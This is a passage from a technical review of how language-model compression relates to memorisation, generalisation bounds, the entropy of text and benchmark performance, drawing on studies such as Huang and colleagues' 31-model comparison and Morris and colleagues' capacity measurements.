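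The clearest result comes from comparing two generations of Meta's models. Most of LLaMA's training text dates from 2017 to 2020, while Llama 2's cutoff is September 2022. The two compressed news from before 2020 about equally well. After that, LLaMA's compression rate rose sharply (a higher rate means worse compression), while Llama 2's stayed level until its cutoff and then rose too. Both models compressed the same articles, so harder news can't explain why only LLaMA got worse in 2021.

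Li and colleagues compared all the models' compression rates on data from 2023 with their rates on data from the previous six years. The table gives these rates in percent. The earlier figures were calculated from the 2023 rates and the published differences.

| Compressor | Wikipedia, 2017–22 | Wikipedia, 2023 | News, 2017–22 | News, 2023 | Papers, 2017–22 | Papers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
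| LLaMA-7B | 7.42 | 7.75 | 8.13 | 8.53 | 9.28 | 9.19 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.57 | 4.67 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 8.39 | 8.38 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.37 | 4.00 | 6.66 | 7.37 | 8.30 | 8.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.53 | 7.64 | 7.43 | 7.83 | 8.46 | 8.37 |
| gzip | 37.78 | 37.66 | 36.49 | 37.29 | 33.07 | 33.00 |

LLaMA-65B needed 31% more space for the 2023 versions of the Wikipedia articles than for the earlier ones. (The paper's text says 20%, which doesn't match its table.) Mistral-7B needed only 1.5% more. Gzip isn't trained, so it gives a rough check on whether the text itself became harder to compress. It did 2% worse on the newer news articles, which accounts for a small part of LLaMA-65B's 10% gap on news. There was no gap between older and newer scientific papers, although LLaMA's training data included such papers.

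The gap reflects more than memorisation, because news from 2023 contains names and events that no earlier text mentions. Even a model that had stored nothing word for word would predict it less well. Other parts of the design make the gap too small. Much of the text in a 2023 Wikipedia article had been online for years. The earlier period also includes about two years of text that LLaMA was not trained on, and several developers did not publish a training cutoff, so their models may have trained on some text from 2023.

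LLaMA-65B used 52% fewer bits than LLaMA-7B on the older Wikipedia text, but only 11% fewer on news from the same years. Better general prediction should help with both, so much of the larger model's advantage on Wikipedia probably comes from having memorised the text.

### Tests on newly published text

In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) compressed 7,000 text samples from July 2026 with 80 base models. The samples cover fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Google's Gemma 4 31B achieved the best overall compression rate, 6.0%. Unlike the earlier study, this one has no before-and-after comparison, so it measures how well models predict new text but not how much they benefit from having seen old text.

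Two versions of Llama 2 appear in both studies, so the results can be roughly compared. On the older versions of the 500 Wikipedia articles, the 13-billion-parameter model's compression rate was 14% lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's. On the new English encyclopedia articles, it was only 4% lower. The larger model's advantage on news was similar in both studies, at 3.5% and 2.9%. The studies used different articles and context lengths, but the pattern again suggests that part of larger models' advantage on old Wikipedia text comes from memorisation.

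Testing a model on newly published text doesn't rule out memorisation. Tan and colleagues point out that the model may have seen a copy from before the official publication, and that developers will eventually train new models on the test data itself. They therefore plan to replace the samples regularly.

### Memorisation as a short prompt

Much of the research on memorisation tests whether a model can reproduce a text word for word. A common method is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether its continuation matches the original exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more training text when they were larger, when the text occurred more often in the training data, and when the prompt was longer.

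This test can miss text that a model has stored but been trained or told not to repeat. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, instead look for the shortest prompt of any kind, even gibberish, that makes the model produce the text. Their adversarial compression ratio is

number of tokens in the text ÷ number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it.

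By one definition, a text is memorised if it has more tokens than the shortest prompt that makes the model output it, so that the ratio of the two lengths is above 1. Nobody can try every prompt, so a program searches for a short one. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to make the target text more likely. If the model then outputs the text, the program tries again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five. The shortest prompt may be shorter than the one the program finds, so this method can miss memorised text.

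They checked the definition on four kinds of text, using the Pythia models. The program never found a prompt shorter than the target for random tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it found one for almost half of a set of famous quotations and for some sentences from Wikipedia. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on invented author profiles and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of this second training, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts could still make it produce many of them.

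The adversarial ratio differs from the lossless compression ratio. Pythia predicts ordinary news well enough to encode it in a fraction of its raw size, but no short prompt could make it write a particular unseen sentence. The adversarial ratio also counts tokens rather than bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, five prompt tokens can carry 78 bits, while arithmetic coding at 3 bits per token would need only 60 bits for a 20-token sentence, so the prompt can be the longer code even when the ratio is 4. The evidence that a high adversarial ratio indicates memorisation comes mainly from the tests on unseen text.

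### Counting memorised bits

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation with ordinary code lengths. They compare the model under study with a reference model that represents what anyone could predict from general knowledge. If L_ref and L_model are the code lengths of a text under the two models, then

memorised bits = L_ref − min(L_ref, L_model).

If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under study, the model under study has memorised 50 bits of it. If the passage takes 230 bits with the model under study, the measured memorisation is zero. The method can therefore detect partial memorisation even when the model never reproduces the passage exactly. In the 2¹⁰⁰ example, a reference model that can do arithmetic also gives the answer a short code, so the correct digits don't count as memorised.

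The result depends on the reference model. In the experiments with real text, the reference model was trained on a larger dataset that included the other model's training text. If the reference model had also memorised a passage, the method would underestimate how much the other model had memorised.

Random data contains no general patterns, so a model can compress it only by memorising it. Morris and colleagues trained small Transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Without memorisation, encoding a token takes 11 bits and encoding a sequence takes 704. For each model, the number of memorised bits rose with the size of the training dataset until it reached a limit, which they took as the model's capacity.

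A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 complete sequences. Across 16 model shapes, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the number of bits in each parameter added only 9% to what the models could memorise. These figures are lower bounds, because a different training method might let the models store more.

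Capacity also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to small Transformers that had to memorise random labels, and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter.

The capacity estimate limits how much memorisation can explain. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so memorisation could save it at most about 0.002 bits per token on average. That saving explains a negligible part of its low loss over the whole training set, even if the estimate from small models is several times too low. But 28.8 billion bits is 3.6 gigabytes, more than 30 times the size of enwik9 when compressed by the best programs. The model could therefore store all of enwik9, so the estimate can't rule out memorisation as the reason for a good compression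 ratio on Wikipedia.

When trained on a small dataset of real text, the small models memorised individual passages. Their predictions of held-out text got worse as the information in the data approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. This may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to use patterns the passages share. With enough training data, the models produced exact completions about as often for training passages as for passages they had never seen, so their general ability to predict text could explain the exact completions.

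Morris and colleagues also tested whether a model's low loss on a passage can be used to identify the passage as training data. This worked well for large models trained on little text and less well as the dataset grew. From their results, they predict that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the loss on an average passage is almost useless for telling whether the model trained on it. Passages that occur many times in the data may still be detectable.

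### Which code length matters

Whether good compression implies good generalisation depends on which code length is short:

- **The training data under the final model:** A model that simply stored its training text could encode it in almost no bits and still predict everything else badly. This code length alone guarantees nothing.
- **The two-part code:** Here the stored text counts as part of the model, so copying the data into the parameters saves nothing. If the total is short, the model must have found patterns that many parts of the data share.
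- **The prequential code:** The model has to predict each batch before training on it, so it can benefit from memorisation only where text repeats. A short code shows that it predicted new text well during the run.

If developers keep training a model on the same batches until it memorises them, its predictions of new text may get much worse, but the prequential code length stays the same. A short prequential code is therefore evidence about the model during the first pass, not after further training.

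### Guarantees from short descriptions

For a two-part code, mathematicians can turn the link into a guarantee. Suppose someone describes a model in L bits, using a scheme chosen before seeing the data, and tests it on n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + Δ · √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible error on one example. There are at most 2^L models with descriptions of L bits. If n is large compared with L, it is unlikely that even one bad model among them does well on all the examples by luck.

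With a million training examples and a model that takes 100,000 bits to describe, the error rate on new examples is at most 19 percentage points higher than on the training examples, with at least 95% probability (δ = 0.05). If the description takes 10 million bits, the limit rises to 186 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points.

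Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for language models. They had to solve several problems:

- **Unlimited loss:** A model that gives the correct token a probability near zero has an enormous loss, but the formula needs a maximum. They mixed the model's predictions with a small share of equal probabilities for all tokens.
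- **Dependent tokens:** Neighbouring tokens are related, so they treated whole documents as the examples.
- **Long descriptions:** They trained models in which a small set of numbers determines all the changes to the random starting parameters.

Their bounds covered models with over 800 million parameters and were better for larger models. But according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the models with useful bounds were compressed so severely that they wrote poor text. That study instead treated each token as an example, which made n much larger, and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 to 4 bits. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived a bound that gets tighter as models grow, provided the training data grows in proportion.

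Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, obtained shorter descriptions by encoding what a student model learns from a teacher. Their bound on the loss, in nats per token, is

loss on new text ≤ loss on training text + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where V is the vocabulary size, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and C is the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter with a vocabulary of 50,000. At 4 bits per parameter, C is 0.139, and the terms without Σ add up to about 2.0 nats. At 1 bit per parameter, close to what requential coding achieved, they add up to about 0.64.

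The bound also predicted overfitting. For a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass. Further passes lowered the training loss but lengthened the model's description enough to outweigh the improvement.

Requential coding describes the student, so the guarantee applies to the student, not the original model. These bounds also assume that the new text comes from the same source as the training text, so they don't guarantee that a model trained in 2020 will do well on news from 2023. A loose bound doesn't show that a model generalises badly, since a shorter description may exist.

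### Does a short prequential code give a guarantee?

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for a similar guarantee using prequential coding. Like Blier and Ollivier, they study image classifiers and subtract the final model's code length for the training labels from the prequential code length. They call the difference the regret.

The main theorem shows that the regret is, on average, at least the number of bits needed to identify the trained parameters among all those that the same training procedure could have produced from the same images with other labels. It requires the final model to give the training labels at least as much probability as someone who knew the parameters and the training procedure could give them. According to Yang and colleagues, this condition can fail if the model fits the data badly or memorises so strongly that the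 parameters practically identify the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

They then derive a limit on the number of test errors, but as stated it never rules out any outcome. It would rule one out only if a random split of the data into training and test examples produced that outcome with a probability below a threshold, which is less than 1 divided by the number of possible splits. With three training and three test examples, there are 20 splits, so every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1/20, which is above the threshold. Even with a regret of zero, the limit allows the network to get every test example wrong.

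The experiments provide better evidence. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss across 540 training runs on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the correlation was also above 0.9 across 99 runs on CIFAR-100. Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined, because the prequential code consists of losses on examples the network had not yet trained on, and both the regret and the gap subtract the final training loss. The study did not test language models.

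A large regret is a warning of memorisation here, whereas a similar excess counts as learned structure in epiplexity. A network that memorises 1,000 random labels with ten possible values has a regret of about 3,320 bits, because after training it can encode those labels in almost no bits. Subtracting its loss on held-out labels, rather than on the memorised ones, would leave no learned structure.

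Compression inside a network can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues cite an encoder that memorises the correct answers for its training data but appears to discard information by the usual information bottleneck measure. That measure does not account for how much the encoder itself depends on the training data.

### The unknown entropy of text

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so we can't tell from a compression rate of 6% how much more a better model could save. For the same reason, comparisons between different texts are unreliable. *Nacrith* (2026) describes a compressor built on a language model released in October 2024. It needed 0.723 bits per byte for a British government report from October 2025 and 0.918 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. *Nacrith* concludes that memorisation was not the main reason for the compressor's good results on standard test files. But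 the report may be more predictable than the novel, and the novel's figure could include a large saving from memorisation.

One way to estimate the entropy is to see where the scores of larger and larger models level off. Tan and colleagues fitted their 80 models with

compression rate = 3.200 · P^(−0.290) + 5.328,

where P is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, even an infinitely large model would need 5.3%, or 0.43 bits per byte. Using only the best models at each size lowers the limit to 5.0%. These limits describe the models in the sample, and better training could change them. The estimate for fiction is especially uncertain. Its fitted limit is 6.0%, but Gemma 4 31B needed 9.2%, and the curve reaches 6.5% only at about 18 quadrillion parameters.

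Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, tried to estimate entropy with less computation. One network read a whole passage and summarised it in 64 numbers, and a second network used the summary to predict the tokens in order. The summary took 512 bits for a passage of 1,024 tokens, or 0.35 nats per token. They added this to the loss. After 33 billion training tokens, the total on full-length passages was 2.64 nats per token, compared with 2.55 for an ordinary model that took about as much computation. They expected their design to overtake the ordinary model at about 46 billion tokens. They did not give a figure for the entropy of English.

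### Training below the entropy

Badger and Neligeorge also argue that a model generalises worse if its training loss falls below the entropy of the text. They reason that the training and test text together can't take fewer bits than their combined entropy. If the entropy is 3 bits per token and the training loss falls to 2.5, the test loss would have to be at least 3.5.

The argument works for a model chosen before anyone sees the data, but not for one that has trained on it. A model could put half its probability on a copy of the training text and divide the other half according to the true probabilities of the language. It would need at most 1 bit to encode the entire training text, and only 1 bit more than the ideal for any other text. Its training loss would be far below the entropy, yet it would generalise almost perfectly. The argument doesn't count the bits needed to describe the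 model, which here contains a copy of the training text.

Overfitting is still common, and one experiment shows a way to reduce it. The experiment trained a Transformer with about 75 million parameters repeatedly on only 50 million tokens. Some runs used the ordinary loss, which training tries to reduce to zero for every token. In other runs, the target for each token's loss was an estimate of that token's entropy. The table gives the lowest loss on held-out text, in nats per token. Dropout, a standard method, randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

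| Training | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3.515 | 3.440 |
| Entropy targets | 3.364 | 3.280 |

The entropy targets lowered the held-out loss by more than 4% in both cases. But the targets came from another model, chosen because it generalised well, so they may have helped by passing on what it had learned about which tokens are predictable. The experiment did not test whether the ordinary runs began to overfit when their loss crossed the estimated entropy.

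## Compression and performance on tasks

Language models that compress text better usually also score higher on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that this relationship was nearly linear across the 31 models they tested. The relationship is much less reliable for comparing two models, or two checkpoints, that compress almost equally well. Their result also describes base models, which developers change a great deal before releasing them as assistants.

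### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested 19 general-purpose models, nine code models and three mathematical models, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the general-purpose models on all twelve benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and the specialised models only on the benchmarks in their own area.

For each area, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's bits per character on matching text and its average score. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a downward-sloping line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The typical error is the root mean square error of the scores relative to the fitted line.

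| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | 98 million characters of GitHub code | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

All the text dated from June to October 2023. The correlation averaged −0.93 over the three areas, and the typical error averaged 3.1 points. Rewording a prompt can change a benchmark score by a few points, so the benchmarks may account for much of this error.

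The relationship also held for most individual benchmarks. It was weaker for HellaSwag, in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage, because many models scored above 80% and had little room to differ. It was also weaker for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The correlation for MMLU was −0.89 when the models compressed web pages and −0.93 when they compressed textbooks, which resemble the questions more closely.

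Compression of web pages predicted mathematical scores much less well than compression of mathematics papers did, and compression of code predicted general knowledge poorly. When models solved mathematical word problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than compression of either alone. The amount of text mattered less than the type, because the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

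Larger models tend to be better at both compression and tests, which accounts for part of the correlation. Among the seven general-purpose models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, the correlation for knowledge, calculated from the published figures, is −0.81, or −0.67 without Mistral-7B. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but compression seems to be a weaker guide to test performance when models are about the same size.

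### Models far from the line

Three models needed almost exactly the same number of bits for the mathematics papers but had very different scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Model | Bits per character | GSM8K | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.483 | 42.8% | 35.3% |
| Yi-6B | 0.483 | 31.1% | 28.0% |
| Falcon-40B | 0.482 | 23.0% | 25.5% |

Huang and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had trained on some of the benchmark material. To check, they averaged the surprisal of the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probability. A very low average suggests that the question was in the model's training data. The Qwen models had unusually low averages on the training questions of GSM8K and on both the training and test questions of MATH, a harder benchmark.

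The researchers therefore left the three Qwen models out of the correlation for mathematics, which would weaken from −0.95 to −0.89 if they were included. Leaving them out is reasonable for relating compression to real mathematical ability, but a developer who wants to predict benchmark scores can't assume that every model was trained without exposure to the benchmark.

The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored well above the line. The version with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 46.6% on the coding tests, while StarCoderBase, which compressed the code slightly better, averaged 33.8%. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek-Coder had trained on private data similar to the tests, but had no reliable way to check.

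### A straight line or a curve

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, argue that the relationship between compression and performance on code is a curve. They first plotted newer code models as the earlier study had and saw no clear correlation. They attributed this partly to using only tests that asked for Python code, and partly to problems with the format of the answers.

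Base models often ignore the requested format. Some write a placeholder such as "todo" instead of a program, which leaves the scoring software nothing to run. To reduce this problem, the researchers briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 examples and stopped once nearly all answers contained usable code. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1.

They then tested the models on a wider set of tasks, including writing programs in several languages, repairing code, explaining it and predicting what it would do. They measured compression on 17 million characters from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. The logarithm of the average score had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character. If that relationship is linear, the score itself rises more steeply as compression improves.

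Xuyang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had seen only the end of this curve, where it looked straight. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose a model's score halves whenever its code length rises by 0.1 bits per character:

| Bits per character | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 80% | 57% | 40% | 28% | 20% | 10% |

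A researcher whose models all have compression ratios between 0.20 and 0.30 could draw a straight line through their benchmark scores, from 80% to 40%. At a ratio of 0.25, the line predicts 60% and the true score is 57%, a gap that benchmark noise would easily hide. But a line drawn from 0.20 to 0.50 predicts 45% at a ratio of 0.35, where the true score is 28%.

How much this kind of curve bends relative to its rise depends only on the width of the range. The earlier coding results also covered a fairly wide range, from 0.225 to 0.393 bits per character. Taking the logarithm of the scores in Huang and colleagues' table leaves the correlation at −0.94, so a line and a curve fit those results about equally well.

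The newer study doesn't settle the question either. It gives an error of 0.115 for the straight line and 0.057 for the curve, but these aren't directly comparable because one is an error in the score and the other is an error in its logarithm. Neither shape can fit the whole range, since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. An S-shaped curve would stay within these limits and could resemble either shape in the middle.

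The fit was also worse for individual tasks than for the average, especially for code repair, whose test cases were few and difficult. The fit was better for Python than for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that bits per character is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding score.

### Other rankings and newer models

*Ranking LLMs by compression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a much smaller study from about the same time as that of Huang and colleagues. Guo, Li and colleagues used five models to compress 10,000 passages of 200 words from Text8, a dataset of cleaned Wikipedia text. Mistral 7B had the best compression ratio, 9.27, followed by Llama 2 7B with 8.66. GPT-2-XL, OPT-IML 1.3B and the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 all had ratios of about 7.

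Better compressors scored higher on all three tasks, but the scores came from other publications. One task compared three of the five models, and the other two compared two each. If the models' order on each task were random, all three orders would match the compression ranking about one time in 24. The larger model also scored higher in almost every comparison, so the results add little to the evidence from 31 models. Because the text came from Wikipedia, some models may have trained on it.

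In September 2026, Tan and colleagues reported a strong association between compression and MMLU scores for much newer models. Their results also show that a ranking can depend on the choice of text. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 compressed English encyclopedia articles to 7.7% of their raw size, compared with 8.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. On articles in other languages, the smaller model compressed better, reaching 9.0% compared with 9.2% for OLMo 3. A ranking based on English text may therefore be a poor guide to tasks in other languages.

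In *Information Capacity*, a study of 56 open models, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) also found large differences between languages. To measure efficiency, they divided the bits a model saved per token by the logarithm of the computation it used per token. Models of different sizes in the same series had similar values, partly because the researchers subtracted a constant from the savings to make the values nearly equal within a series.

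Text length can also reverse a ranking. Huang and colleagues left long contexts for future work, but Tan and colleagues measured compression at different positions in long scientific papers. They compared Qwen3-8B with the 7-billion-parameter RWKV7 model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. RWKV7's compression rate was 0.07 percentage points better between 1 and 2 kilobytes into a paper, but 0.37 points worse between 16 and 32 kilobytes. Scores on short passages may therefore be a poor guide to which model will do better on a task that involves a long document.

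Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and researchers can measure how compressible that reasoning is. This measure describes text the model has written rather than how well the model predicts other people's text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used such a measure to rank ten models on several reasoning benchmarks. The ranking on one benchmark correlated only weakly with the rankings on three others (−0.15 to 0.32). The measure may help to spot repetitive reasoning, but it isn't a stable guide to which model is better.

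### Why the line may not order two checkpoints

Compression can correlate strongly with task scores across many models and still often misrank models that compress almost equally well. In Huang and colleagues' table for knowledge and common sense, 19 pairs of models differ by no more than 0.01 bits per character, excluding one exact tie. In 6 of those pairs, the model that compressed better had the lower score. This happened in only 12 of the 151 pairs that were further apart. In one of those 12, Llama-2-13B needed 0.581 bits per character and scored 55.7%, while Mistral-7B needed 0.605 and scored 57.1%.

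Late checkpoints of one run usually have similar code lengths. On the fitted line for knowledge, a reduction of 0.01 bits per character corresponds to a gain of about 1.4 points. Two checkpoints whose code lengths differ by 1%, or about 0.006 bits per character, should differ by about 0.8 points, which is less than the line's typical error of 1.9 points.

Checkpoints of one run do have more in common than models from different companies. They share a tokenizer, an architecture and a mixture of training data, so some of the errors that affect comparisons between models should cancel out. Huang and colleagues also mention several earlier studies that linked benchmark scores to loss within a single run or series of models. But that evidence has to come from checkpoints, because a comparison between finished models can't provide it. This invented example shows why:

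| Checkpoint | Bits per character | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, earlier | 0.60 | 50% |
| Model A, later | 0.59 | 49% |
| Model B, earlier | 0.55 | 58% |
| Model B, later | 0.54 | 57% |

The correlation across all four checkpoints is −0.95, as strong as any in the study of 31 models. Yet each model's score fell by a point as its compression improved. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two models, which might differ in size or training data. Real models can also lose accuracy on particular tasks as their compression improves, as Pythia temporarily did when choosing between two names.

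Huang and colleagues add that the linear relationship they found may apply only to well-trained models. A model that can't yet solve any of a test's problems will score near zero or chance, even as its compression improves. Early in training, compression may therefore improve for a long time before a particular benchmark score changes.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two models can also differ in ability when their losses are the same. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used artificial text, for which they could calculate the true probabilities and therefore the lowest possible loss. Some of the text came from randomly generated grammars, some from a simple statistical process with hidden states, and some from an existing language model.

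The researchers trained their models to fill in a hidden token using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. They then tested what the models had learned about the process that generated the text, such as the grammatical category of part of a sentence. Many of the tests used linear probing, in which the researchers froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations.

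They found three ways to get different results from models with practically the same loss:

- **Longer training:** Accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off.
- **Larger models:** Accuracy improved with size by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.
- **A different training method:** The researchers added a second goal that was meant to make the model worse at later tasks without raising its loss.

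The table shows how the training method affects a model with 235 million parameters. In the last row, the classifier uses the true probabilities from a look-up table instead of internal representations.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful goal | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

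The look-up table has the lowest possible loss and the worst results on both tasks. A compressor uses only a model's output probabilities, but a new classifier uses the representations that produce them. Ordinary training had arranged those representations so that the grammar was easy to extract.

Liu and colleagues connect the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and the model trained with the harmful goal scored 50.2%. The loss curved more than twice as sharply around the lower-scoring model's parameters. The researchers also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, random variation between training batches keeps moving a model towards flatter regions after it reaches the lowest loss. This could explain why longer training helped.

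One limit of this result is that the differences appeared when researchers trained the models further or attached a classifier. Without those changes, two models that give identical probabilities for every possible input will answer every prompt equally well, even if their representations differ. Another limit is that real language models haven't reached the lowest possible loss, so two models can have the same average loss and still make different predictions. For example, one may be better at code and the other at news.

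Gu and colleagues reply using prequential coding, which measures compression by the loss throughout training, not only at the end. If a large model reaches the same final loss as a small one but gets there sooner, it has compressed its training data into fewer bits. On this view, the better performance of larger models at the same final loss supports the idea that training is compression.

The reply is a short remark rather than an experiment, and it addresses only model size. It doesn't explain the model trained with the harmful goal unless that model also learned more slowly, and it can't apply to the look-up table, which has no loss curve. It also doesn't help with training after the loss has levelled off, because the whole-run compression ratio keeps rising then even if the model's abilities have stopped improving.

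### Training after pretraining

Pretraining reduces the code length of ordinary text. The stages that follow, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, have other goals and don't reward the model for predicting a typical web page. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good responses. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward, such as correct solutions or answers people prefer.

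Compression can get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose people on the web answer a certain question correctly 50% of the time, give one wrong answer 30% of the time, and give a second wrong answer 20% of the time. A base model that has learned these frequencies exactly needs an average of 1.49 bits to encode an answer from the web. If it picks answers according to its probabilities, it is right half the time. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the correct answer to 98% and leaves 1% for each wrong one. The model is now almost always right, but it needs an average of 3.34 bits to encode those web answers.

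Few published measurements follow both compression and task scores through these stages. The available results mostly show that scores can change without a matching change in general ability. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company DeepSeek in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points, but did not change scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. Similarly, the brief format training in the study of code models was meant to let the models show abilities they already had, but Xuyang and colleagues don't report how it affected compression.

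A base model's compression may still help predict how good the finished assistant will be. Huang and colleagues report early evidence of this for mathematical reasoning, but only for LLaMA models. If compression does predict this, a developer could use the compression ratio to choose a base model and then rely on task scores during the later stages of training.

### Predictors and order-preserving compressors

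The benchmark studies are experiments, and no theorem guarantees their results. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove a different link, between next-token predictors and a particular type of compressor. They mention the correlation with benchmark scores as a motivation, but their theorems cover only code lengths and prediction losses.

A compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, if sorting texts alphabetically gives the same order as sorting their compressed binary codes. Arithmetic coding has this property because it arranges the intervals for possible texts in alphabetical order between 0 and 1.

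Suppose that a model's average loss on a complete text is δ bits above the entropy of the source. The theorem has two parts:

- From this model, one can build a monotone compressor whose average code length is at most δ + 2 bits above the entropy.
- From a monotone compressor that is δ bits above the entropy, one can build a next-token predictor that is also at most δ bits above it.

The 2 extra bits are the overhead of arithmetic coding for the whole text. Both constructions run in polynomial time.

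The second part works by decoding random bits. If a text's code is 10 bits long, a random string starts with that code with probability 1/1,024. Likely texts have shorter codes, so they come out more often. Because the compressor preserves order, all the random strings that decode to texts starting with "th" form one unbroken range. A program can find each end of the range by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval where the end could be. If that range covers 10% of all random strings and the range for "the" covers 8%, the probability of "e" after "th" is 0.8.

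Delétang and colleagues used a simpler method, which compares compressed lengths before and after adding a symbol and works with any compressor. Because those lengths are whole numbers of bits, the method can introduce a rounding error at every step. Suppose the true probabilities of two symbols are 0.6 and 0.4, and the method gives both 0.5. The error adds 0.029 bits per symbol, or 29 bits over 1,000 symbols. The new method avoids this accumulation by taking all its probabilities from one consistent set of complete texts.

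Without the condition about order, the equivalence probably fails. Mazor and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, an efficient compressor can shorten text from some sources all the way to the entropy, while every efficient next-token predictor has an extra loss on those sources that grows in proportion to the length of the text. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most researchers believe they exist, and much of modern cryptography relies on them.

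For example, a source could choose 100 random bits as a seed, use a pseudorandom generator to stretch them into 900 bits, and write those 900 bits first and the seed last. A compressor can keep only the final 100 bits, because the decoder can recompute the rest. A model that reads from left to right has to predict the 900 bits before it sees the seed, and no efficient model can do much better than guessing at random. If the source wrote the seed first, the same 900 bits would be easy to predict.

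If one-way functions don't exist, any efficient and nearly optimal compressor can be turned into a good predictor, with a small error, provided that an efficient program can generate the source. Mazor and colleagues suggest that the condition about order helps explain why predictors built from ordinary compressors perform so badly. Another likely reason, they acknowledge, is that language models use far more computation than programs such as gzip.
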